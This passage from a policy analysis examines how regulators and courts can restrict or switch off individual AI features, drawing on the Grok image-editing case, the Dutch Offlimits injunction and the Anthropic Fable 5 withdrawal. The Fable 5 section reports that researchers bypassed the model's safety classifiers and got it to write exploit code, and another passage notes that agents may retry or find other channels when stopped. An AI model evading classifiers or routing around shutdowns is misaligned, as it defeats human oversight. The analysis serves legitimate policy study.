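A ban on the whole app still belongs at the top of the series. When a company has ignored every lesser measure, more is at stake than the harm from one feature, because other companies will conclude that they can ignore the authority too. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in 2024 in roughly these circumstances, after the company had openly defied its orders.

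### Tests and objections

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years, but it has rarely been tested directly. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker carried out one of the few direct tests in 2009, using Australian companies' dealings with the national competition and consumer authority. They found little sign that officials enforced the law in a tit-for-tat way, and only a little evidence that companies behaved better when they did. These findings count against any claim that the pyramid has been shown to work. But because officials seem to have seldom followed it, the study is a weak test of what would happen if an authority did so consistently.

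The *responsive regulation* page on Braithwaite's own website lists more favourable studies, including a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and three colleagues of research on deterring corporate crime. That review found more support for combinations of measures than for any single one. This fits the pyramid, but a combination can work even if its parts aren't applied in a particular order. Economists have measured the effect of fines on polluters much more closely than the effect of rising sanctions on any group.

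The best-known critique is Baldwin and Black's *Really responsive regulation* (2008). They object that raising sanctions step by step makes no sense when the danger is very great, and the authority may have to start near the top of the scale. They add that gradual escalation can waste time on firms that would never have responded to persuasion, and that returning to milder measures is difficult once punishment has soured the relationship. A firm may also respond mainly to its competitors or to the culture of its industry, whatever the regulator does.

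The objection about urgency is the most serious one for AI features. Most of the surge in Grok's images took place within two weeks, so an authority that spent a fortnight on persuasion would have missed it. But an authority doesn't have to start every case on the bottom step of the ladder. It can suspend a feature at once when the harm is severe and hard to undo, and keep persuasion for smaller failings. The basic formula also covers the point about competition. If a company expects to lose users to a rival that has already released a similar feature, G is larger, so the sanction has to be larger or more likely.

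A series of sanctions that starts with a warning has a further weakness, since the warning itself takes nothing from the company. In the worked example, a company that is warned before any suspension can release the feature, earn its 40, and keep all of it by withdrawing the feature when the warning arrives. Malaysia's notices to X worked this way, and even the block that followed did not take back what X had already gained.

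Defenders of the pyramid can reply that most firms don't think this way. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles believed that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was credible. He based these percentages on impression rather than measurement. They are also less reassuring when there are only a few very large platforms, because one company that tries to evade the rules can do most of the harm.

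Tit for tat gives up only one round to each company, provided that the authority keeps the company's record from one feature to the next. If every new feature started again with a warning, a company that released ten unsafe features would get ten warnings instead of one. The authority can also publish the first case as a warning to the whole industry, so that the next company to release the same kind of feature starts on a higher step. Apple's warning could not do this because it was private.

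Some regulators reverse the pyramid, starting strictly and easing off later. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials enforcing new energy-efficiency requirements who became more flexible and cooperative once they knew how firms behaved and whether they were willing to comply. Starting strictly means companies no longer get a first warning without a penalty, and it suits a new kind of product about which the authority knows little. But it also treats careful companies as suspects, which Braithwaite warned against based on his fieldwork. For an AI feature, a short suspension that ends as soon as the company shows the problem is fixed would probably limit the harm to careful companies.

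### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A ladder of sanctions enforces a safety standard, and a poorly chosen standard can do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a minimum safety level can leave a product less safe than it would have been with no rule.

The model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and puts some effort into making it safe. A second company adapts the AI model for a particular use and can add more safety. Customers pay for safety, and the companies share the revenue. Each company's cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last.

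In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety. If the developer and a second company split it equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the second company, but not the developer, to bring the product to at least 0.49. The developer knows the second company must meet this requirement regardless, so it stops spending on safety. The second company adds the full 0.49 and is left with a profit of about 0.005, just enough to keep it in the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

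That drop is small, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one near the bottom of that range reduces it by almost a quarter. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety. If the regulator sets minimums for both companies, 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies make more profit than without regulation. Each was willing to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rule gives both that assurance.

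The result depends on several assumptions. Companies in the model always obey the rule or leave the market, so the model tests weak standards, not weak sanctions. The result is therefore not evidence that a mild first sanction would backfire. The model also assumes that safer products earn more, which is doubtful for a feature that attracts users partly because it has few limits.

The model also requires two companies with separate interests. At the time of the Grok case, xAI owned X, so moving the cost of safety from one to the other would have saved their owner nothing. The model is more relevant to an app that rents its AI from an outside developer. If an authority sets a low standard for the app company alone, the developer may do less about safety than before, so setting requirements for both would be safer.

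## Whether one AI feature can be switched off separately

An authority can credibly threaten to suspend an AI feature only if the rest of the service can run without it. How separable a feature is depends on how the company built it and where in the system it operates. If X removed its image-editing button, posts and messages would work as before, but people could still send the same requests to Grok's account or website.

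### Five classes of deployment correction

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early classification of the ways a developer can restrict an AI model after releasing it. They were writing about the most capable models and about catastrophic risks that testing before release might miss. Their five classes are:

- **User-based restrictions.** The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps access only for an approved list.
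- **Access frequency limits.** It caps the number of prompts, users or applications, or how often the model can call other software.
- **Capability or feature restrictions.** It filters dangerous outputs, shortens the text the model can take into account, stops customers from retraining the model, or limits how far it can act on its own.
- **Use case restrictions.** It bans high-stakes uses, replaces a general model with a narrower one, or cuts off tools such as web browsing.
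- **Shutdown.** It withdraws the model, cuts the power, destroys the model, or keeps it offline until an independent review approves its return.

A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case, a company learns that people are using its model to destabilise a small country's government, so it lowers the hourly prompt limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues favoured partial measures because they expected shutdowns to become harder as more businesses came to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before much depended on either.

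These measures work only while the developer controls the model. Once people can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they can run it without the restrictions.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" and would require large developers to be able to suspend a "use pattern", which could mean one kind of request regardless of who sends it. It also mentions moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. X geoblocked Grok, and the 2023 classification has no separate entry for restrictions by region. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places to stop an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. These places range from the model down to the power supply. Different companies often control them, and stopping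 an agent at one place can leave it running elsewhere.

### Where a company can restrict a feature

For a feature inside a larger app, a company can intervene at seven main points.

| Point of restriction | What stops | What keeps running | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button or account that calls the feature | Requests made from that place | The model and every other route to it | Use the chatbot's own app or website |
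| Model version | Everything that version does | Features that use other models | Switch to another version or a rival's model |
| Tools, such as an image editor or web browser | Actions through that tool | Conversation and other tools | Get the same result with a different tool |
| Input and output filters | Requests or results the filter recognises | Everything else, including what the filter misses | Reword the request |
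| User groups | Use by the excluded people | The full feature for everyone else | Open, buy or borrow another account |
| Regions | Use from the blocked country | The full feature elsewhere | Connect through a VPN |
| Usage rates | Requests above the cap | Harmful requests below the cap | Wait, or spread requests over several accounts |

Removing a button is simple, but it leaves the other ways to reach the feature. Withdrawing the model version blocks all of them, but people also lose everything else they used that version for.

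Filters are a compromise because a company can apply them everywhere a feature is available and still allow harmless requests. On 14 January, however, X's limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Filters also make mistakes, and a stricter filter lets less harm through but blocks more harmless requests.

Usage limits suit harms that grow with volume. A cap at the rate Grok's account was posting images before the surge would have prevented about 93% of those posted during it, but still allowed about 35,000 a day. One image is enough to harm the person in it, so a cap could only have supplemented a filter.

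Cutting off a tool may not stop a feature that can act on a user's behalf. Perez notes that the agent's program may retry or find another channel, and that no restriction recalls messages it has sent or reverses payments it has made. A company therefore needs to undo completed actions as well as prevent new ones.

A company can exclude a group of users only if it can tell who belongs to the group. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who reach a model through another company's app may be much harder to identify. The Dutch court's order against xAI raises a related problem, because a company can't easily tell who lives in the Netherlands. Nationality is even harder to determine, since neither an internet address nor a payment card reveals it.

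### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

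Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told the US government on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave it 90 minutes to do so.

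A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either of two models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

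Anthropic could therefore switch off two versions within hours without affecting its other products, but it could not exclude one group of users. But better identity checks might not have kept the models online. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising that the order effectively meant taking them offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If that account is right, the government wanted a full withdrawal from the start and used a rule about foreign nationals to get it.

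The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' account of the letter in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with the officials' thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed it or paused access.

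Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to such bypasses is probably impossible at present, so the government's standard would halt almost all releases of the most capable models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

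These comparisons came from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, but outside experts broadly supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that software defenders would normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The government released no detailed evidence in reply. Still, one demonstration with ordinary results cannot prove that the same bypass would never produce anything worse. Temporarily restricting cybersecurity requests would have been easier to defend than cutting off both models for every purpose.

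Lawyers also disagreed about the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expressed doubt that access to a model on a company's own servers counts as an export.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to named organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's letter. Anthropic could enforce this restriction because it could check whether a user belonged to an approved organisation.

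The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July with a new classifier, after government testers had rejected earlier changes. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

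A filter against one technique eventually replaced the withdrawal of two models. By then, businesses that had built products on the models had lost access to them without warning. One of them, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Rasser proposes a scale of remedies for such cases. A narrow bypass would require a patch and monitoring, while a moderate increase in the risk of misuse would lead to narrower access and more detailed logging. If people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the government could restrict access temporarily. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. This would have given officials more choices in June, but Anthropic would have put the case near the bottom of the scale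 and the government near the top. Rasser therefore wants an independent agency to test such claims, with a first review within 72 hours. Even a correct finding would be of limited use if the company could not restrict part of the model at short notice.

### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, and to identify what is missing when nobody does. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements under a fixed procedure and decided many of the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

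In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. Withdrawing the system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. For example, a security robot that ran into a small child at a shopping mall resumed its patrol, and the mall did not take its robots out of use until days later.

The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. Companies withdrew or suspended it in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. An automatic technical cut-off, the nearest thing to a "kill switch", stopped it in only 32.

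Among the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez found 340 in which somebody could have stopped the system. In another 506, the technology to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. In the remaining 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

Legal authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm and 83% of those involving information, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm. It was the missing element in just 14% of the cases involving AI agents, so the usual obstacle there was that nobody had built a way to stop them.

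The study assumes that the obstacle to stopping a feature like Grok's image editor is legal and not technical, so these results don't test that claim, though they seem to support it. Perez's rules automatically classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Perez acknowledges that the overall result depends heavily on this choice. A reader who gave more weight to the difficulty of filtering such content reliably would class many of these cases as technical.

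The coding was also uncertain. The two AI models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez reports no rate of agreement for the choice between legal and technical gaps. He rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

The database contains only publicly reported incidents, and a harm that a company quietly prevents is less likely to appear in it. The 80% is therefore not an estimate for harmful AI systems in general. Perez's categories also don't distinguish between switching off one feature and shutting down a whole service, so the study provides little evidence on whether one feature can be switched off separately.

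### A duty to build separable features

Perez proposes requiring every company that controls a point where an AI agent could be stopped to maintain the means of stopping it and to use them when ordered. Few existing rules go that far. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies he surveyed, only seven include a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Microsoft's internal standard comes closer than most to covering the separate shutdown of features, since it calls for developers to describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every endpoint. But it is a company's own policy, and it presupposes that developers have built the switch.

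The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to cut off users, suspend an account and shut a model down. It would require the government only to consider whether developers must also be able to disable a single capability. The government could issue emergency orders only after certain incidents, such as a loss of control, or unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A flood of sexualised images would probably not qualify.

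The best argument for a broader duty is that a company can benefit from making a feature hard to remove. In the earlier worked example, suspending the feature cost the public 5 and prevented 100 of harm. If the company built the feature so deeply into its app that suspension would cost the public 150, the authority would no longer want to suspend it, and its threat to do so would not be credible. This could happen unintentionally, since engineers may combine features simply because it is cheaper. A duty to keep features separable would keep the threat credible whether or not the company meant to weaken it.

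Separability can weaken deterrence, because it can also reduce the company's loss from a suspension. If that loss fell from 60 to 45 in the same example, the chance of suspension needed to deter the release would rise from 67% to 89%. So the duty would need to be combined with fines that take away what the company earned.

Separate off switches also raise practical objections. Building and testing extra controls costs money, which matters more to a small developer than to X. Attackers might use any remote off switch, so Perez wants companies to verify who sent an order and whether that person has the authority to give it. Governments may be tempted to use an easy switch to suppress features they merely dislike. Some AI functions, such as ranking posts in a feed, are so central that a company could only replace them with a simpler version.

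These objections support a limited duty for large platforms. Before launching a new AI feature, a company could be required to show that it can disable the feature on every route it controls, disable it in a single country, and return to an earlier version. It should also have a fallback ready for customers who depend on the feature, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. The duty should not extend to sorting users by nationality, which would mean checking the identity documents of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

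Much of this should be feasible for a company like X, which restricted Grok by subscription, region and type of request within a few weeks in January. But X took those steps only after the harm had spread, and in 340 of Perez's incidents nobody used a stop that was already available. A duty to build the switch would therefore achieve little unless an authority could also order the company to use it.

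## Orders against a single feature

A feature-level order is a binding order to stop, restrict or change one function while the rest of the service continues. It needs more careful drafting than a ban on a whole app. An order to block grok.com needs little more than the address, but an order about one thing Grok does must specify:

- which company has to act
- what the product may no longer do
- where the order applies, and whom it protects
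- when the company must comply
- how the company must show that it has complied
- what it will pay if it hasn't

Suppose a court simply told X to stop Grok making indecent pictures. One company built Grok and two others ran X in different parts of the world, so each could say the order was meant for another. Engineers would have to guess whether a picture of someone in a bikini counted as indecent. If the order named no territory, the companies would probably choose the narrowest one they could defend, and without a deadline they could take months to comply.

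In American federal courts, an injunction must be precise to be valid. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, against the medical laboratory LabMD. The order required "reasonable" data security, and the court held that this standard was too vague to enforce.

### Banning an output, a function or an integration

An authority can ban a type of output, such as sexual images of real people who have not consented, and let the company decide how to prevent it. This approach takes little away from harmless users. But a single banned image puts the company in breach, and someone has to judge individual images, including whether the person shown consented.

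Banning a function, such as all editing of photographs of people, is easier to check because an inspector only has to see whether the tool still works. But the ban also blocks harmless uses, such as brightening a family photograph.

The FTC used a function ban against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, in December 2023. The FTC said Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and that the system had wrongly flagged customers, some of whom staff followed, searched or accused. The settlement barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years, however accurate it became, and made it delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. The pharmacies stayed open. Rite Aid had stopped using the system three years earlier, so the ban prevented a return to it rather than ending a continuing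 harm. The chain closed its last stores in 2025, so the case provides little evidence of how such a ban works over time.

An authority can also forbid the larger service that hosts the feature from offering it. X, for example, would have to remove Grok but could keep posts and messages. This is useful when the authority can act against the host but not the developer. However, a host that rents its AI from another company often can't repair the model and can only remove the feature, so users also lose everything else the feature did.

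Legislatures can ban a function for every company at once, which makes the objection about overblocking more serious. Minnesota passed the first American ban on "nudify" tools. Stan (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*, reported that xAI was asking a court to strike it down, arguing that the First Amendment protects such tools. On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily suspended the law at xAI's request, according to News.at's *US-Gericht stoppt KI-Nacktbild-Verbot nach Klage von Musks* (2026). The suspension does not settle whether the law is constitutional. An order against one company, based on evidence of what its product does, can be narrower and is probably easier to defend. Vergnolle notes that an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, and asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce the ones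 it had.

Some plaintiffs want a court to require safeguards as well as forbid a result. Jess Asato, a British MP, has sued over fake images of her that people made with Grok. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that she wants the court to compel xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. The company denied liability in its defence, as Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reported in November.

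A court can order a result and leave the engineering to the company, which makes the usual objection, that judges would end up designing products, much weaker. The objection is a good reason not to prescribe a particular filter, because a judge sees one version of a system, through evidence that two opposing sides have chosen, and a filter that works this month may be useless after the next update. A court could also require the company to explain its solution, as the judge in Amsterdam did.

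### The case that Offlimits brought

*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. The article calls the result the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexual content.

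Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February 2026 and got no answer. It applied to the court on 19 February, and the court ruled 35 days later, on 26 March. By then, 87 days had passed since the date usually given for the editing feature's launch, and the worst of the surge was long over.

Offlimits used a Dutch procedure for urgent cases, in which a judge decides what is plausible without a full trial. Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests. The Amsterdam District Court applied lighter entry requirements because Offlimits had a non-profit aim and was not asking for damages, so Offlimits did not have to name any victims. The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate, but they did not reply to its letter until well after it had summoned them to court.

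The judge needed two legal grounds. The ground for pictures that undress real people was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Grok processes a person's data when it alters their photograph, and it did so without checking for consent. The privacy policies of xAI and X's Irish company named the two companies as responsible for the data of people in the Netherlands, which also helped give a Dutch court jurisdiction over the companies.

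Sexual images of children may show a child who does not exist, so they do not always involve anyone's personal data. For these images, the judge relied on Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, under which a person can act unlawfully by breaching unwritten standards of proper conduct. Neither this article nor data protection law mentions AI. A court can therefore act against a new AI feature before any legislature passes a law on it, although a specific ban like the EU's should shorten the argument.

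The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims, so the argument was mostly about whether their safeguards worked. They said that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could guarantee complete compliance, which the judge found inconsistent. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such prompts are forbidden. Offlimits had made Grok undress a man in a photograph three days after the companies' lawyers categorically denied that this was possible.

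The judge found reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked and granted the order because the companies had not dispelled it. Offlimits did not have to show how often the safeguards failed. That is a low threshold, but the judge reasoned that the companies would never pay a penalty if they really had made such images impossible, as they claimed.

This answer is less reassuring for a company whose filter stops nearly everything, since one failure is still a breach. Under Dutch law, a court can suspend or reduce a penalty if the company is unable to comply, and courts generally read a prohibition in light of its purpose. But the company would still be relying on a later judge to excuse failures that the order, read literally, forbids.

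The wording also leaves some doubt about what is forbidden, because the order does not define "partially undressed". The judge discussed a picture of a fictional girl in a semi-transparent top but did not decide whether it was illegal, saying that such questions depend on context. It is also unclear whether the order bans an output or a function. It forbids sexual images made with a "functionality" that undresses people without their express consent, so Grok could arguably keep the function with the consent of the person in the picture, though having the user tick a box would probably not be enough.

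### What each of the three companies had to do

The judgment gave the developer and the two companies that run X separate duties.

| Company | Role | What it may not do | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.AI LLC | Develops Grok | Generate or distribute sexual images that undress people without their express consent | People who live in the Netherlands |
| X.AI LLC | Develops Grok | Produce, distribute, offer, display or possess sexual images generated by Grok that are child pornography under Dutch law | Acts in the Netherlands |
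| X Corp. | Runs X outside the European Economic Area (EEA) and the UK | Offer Grok as part of X while Grok breaches the ban on undressing people | Images of people who live in the Netherlands |
| X Internet Unlimited Company | Runs X in the EEA and the UK | Offer Grok as part of X while Grok breaches either ban | Both kinds of image |

The judge included the two X companies because Grok and X were closely connected. Neither company had argued that X did more to stop illegal images from spreading than Grok did to avoid making them. Any doubt about whether Grok's safeguards worked therefore applied equally to whether X could keep the images off the platform.

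The ban on the X companies applies only "as long as" Grok is in breach, so X can restore Grok once xAI fixes the problem, without asking the court first. But the ban covers all of Grok's functions on X, not just image editing, so during a breach people on X also lose a chatbot that they may be using to summarise the news. This risks overblocking, though the loss is much smaller than the loss from blocking X, and xAI can avoid it by complying.

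If the host and the developer had different owners, such a condition would give the host a reason to test the AI model and press the developer to fix it. Because xAI owned X, the division of duties mainly kept each company from blaming another. It also made one EU-based company subject to the order.

Each company had to confirm in writing to Offlimits that it had complied, and explain how. The order does not require independent testing. It sets no deadline for this confirmation and no grace period for the bans, but under Dutch law penalties cannot start to accumulate until the winning party has served the judgment.

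Two of the duties to report appear to contain numbering mistakes. In the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), clause 5.6 requires X Corp. to confirm that it has obeyed clause 5.4, which sets xAI's penalty. It should presumably refer to clause 5.5, the ban on X Corp. Clause 5.9 has a similar mistake. The intention is clear and a Dutch court can correct obvious errors, but a company could still cite them to contest a penalty for failing to send the required letter.

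Each company owes Offlimits a periodic penalty of €100,000 for every day, or part of a day, on which it disobeys. The judge capped the total at €10 million per company:

€10,000,000 ÷ €100,000 per day = 100 days

If all three companies disobeyed, they would together owe €300,000 a day, reaching a total of €30 million after 100 days. After that, they would owe nothing more for disobeying unless Offlimits obtained another order.

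The daily sum also stays the same however serious the breach. xAI owes €100,000 for a day with one forbidden image, a day with a thousand, or a day on which it fails to send the letter. The penalty gives xAI a reason to comply fully, but if it expects at least one failure a day, it has no financial reason to reduce the number. A smaller daily sum with an additional charge for each image would have given it such a reason, though the parties would then have had to count the images.

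### Why a Dutch order may bind worldwide

News reports, such as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), tended to describe the order as a ban within the Netherlands. That is accurate for the part of the order on child pornography, because the judge held that a Dutch court could not decide whether images of fictional people were lawful abroad. xAI could comply with that part by blocking the output for users in the Netherlands, provided the block worked.

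Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the ban on undressing depends on where the person in the picture lives. If someone in Brazil uploads a photograph of a woman who lives in Utrecht and Grok undresses her, xAI has breached the order. Blocking users in the Netherlands would not prevent this. The judge deliberately extended the ban on X Corp. abroad too, reasoning that a person who lives in the Netherlands suffers the harm there even if X distributes the picture elsewhere.

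The judgment's ban covers undressing Dutch residents in photographs, so Grok would not breach it by undressing somebody who lives in Brazil. But xAI cannot reliably tell where the people in photographs live, so the only practical way to protect Dutch residents is to refuse such requests for everyone. Offlimits (2026) therefore concluded that Grok may no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world, although the judgment contains no explicit worldwide ban.

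A worldwide order lets one country's judge set a rule for users who never voted for that country's laws. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about insults on Facebook, that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering a host to remove illegal content worldwide, within the limits of international law. The argument against worldwide effect is weak for Grok, because xAI did not defend the images and said it already applied its safeguards globally. It would be much stronger for content such as political satire, which some countries protect and others punish.

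Two of the three companies are American, and Offlimits might need an American court's help to collect the penalty from their assets there. Collecting from the Irish company is easier because EU countries enforce each other's judgments, but the Dutch court would first have to determine the final amount owed.

### After the judgment

By early December 2026, there were no public reports that the companies had appealed or that a penalty had fallen due. Their four-week appeal period ended on 23 April. An appeal would not by itself have suspended the order, because the judge made it enforceable immediately.

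The lack of news is weak evidence that they complied. Offlimits would have to notice a breach and claim the money, and the parties could settle that claim privately. Under Dutch law, a claim to a periodic penalty also lapses after six months unless the creditor acts to preserve it. It is hard to say whether the order changed Grok or whether xAI would have improved its filters anyway under pressure from other authorities.

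Offlimits is using the method again in an urgent case against Meta over its camera glasses, brought with the Dutch campaign group The Firewall. The Firewall's *Stop de Meta AI bril* gives 10 December as the expected date of the judgment. In September the two groups made a similarly conditional demand, that Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica take the glasses off the market for as long as people can film secretly with them. They also wanted Meta to stop processing recordings of people who had not given their express consent.

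At the hearing on 26 November, Meta's lawyers argued that a provider is not responsible for misuse of the glasses, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta* (2026). This resembles xAI's argument that Grok is only a tool, which did not prevent an injunction in March. But the new demand would stop sales of the whole product, including to people who only want to listen to music, so Meta could more easily argue that it is disproportionate.

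### Interim measures against TikTok Lite and WhatsApp

An interim measure is a temporary order that an authority issues before its final decision in a case. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can impose one on a very large platform if the matter is urgent, users risk serious damage, and there is an initial case that the platform has broken the law.

In April 2024 the European Commission threatened an order against the rewards programme in TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the video app that had just launched in France and Spain. The programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for things like Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that this would encourage addictive use, particularly among children. TikTok should have assessed the risks before launching the programme, but it missed the Commission's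 deadline for handing over an assessment.

On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the programme throughout the EU. It gave TikTok two days to respond. On the second day TikTok voluntarily suspended the programme. In August it promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made these promises binding 105 days after opening the case, so TikTok could be fined for breaking them.

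The TikTok case is good evidence that a threat against one feature can work quickly. The threat did not extend to videos or accounts, so TikTok had strong reason to believe the Commission would act. The programme was also new and ran in only two EU countries, so it was easy to give up. A company would probably resist harder over a feature that already earned a lot of money.

Without the promise not to launch a substitute, a company could rename a feature and relaunch it. The Amsterdam order instead addresses this problem by describing what the function does to people in photographs, whatever xAI calls it.

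To act quickly, the authority imposes an interim measure before anyone has fully tested the evidence. No court ever decided whether TikTok's rewards were addictive. Acting this early seems acceptable for a voucher scheme, but a long suspension could ruin a small company whose only product later turns out to be lawful. An interim measure should therefore have an end date or an early review.

Competition authorities have also used interim measures for AI in messaging apps. Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms so that, from 15 January 2026, other companies could no longer offer general-purpose chatbots there, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December 2025, and Brazil's issued a similar order in January. In February the European Commission told Meta it intended to impose interim measures too. In March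 Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee.

These measures protected competitors and did not address unsafe output. They kept AI services available, whereas the Dutch order restricted one. But they show that an authority can change one set of terms inside a messaging app without interrupting anyone's messages. They were also easier to limit by territory. Meta exempted people with Italian and Brazilian telephone numbers from the new terms, and a country code, though imperfect, is much easier to check than where a stranger in a photograph lives.

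### How Apple removed a feature to keep selling its watches

An order against a whole product can lead the company itself to remove one feature. In October 2023 the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents, ruled against Apple in a dispute with the medical technology company Masimo over patents on measuring blood oxygen. The order barred Apple from importing watches with that function, including the Series 9 and Ultra 2, then its newest models.

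An appeals court briefly suspended the ban, which took effect again on 18 January 2024. Apple then began selling those models in the United States with blood-oxygen measurement disabled in software. The rest of the watch worked as before. Apple knew its own product and had a strong reason to find the smallest change that would keep it on sale, so the Commission did not have to work out how to separate the function from the rest of the watch.

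This approach would suit an unsafe AI feature only if the authority were willing to ban the product. The Trade Commission was willing because it routinely blocks infringing imports and Americans could buy plenty of other watches. Few authorities would be as willing to block X. The conditional ban in Amsterdam uses the same method on a smaller scale, because X stands to lose Grok rather than the whole network.

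In August 2025 Apple brought back blood-oxygen readings after US customs officials accepted a redesign that does the calculation on the user's iPhone instead of the watch. A company may lawfully design around a patent because a patent protects a particular invention. An order against an unsafe feature has to describe the harm as well as the technology, so that the company can't comply with a redesign that leaves the harm in place.

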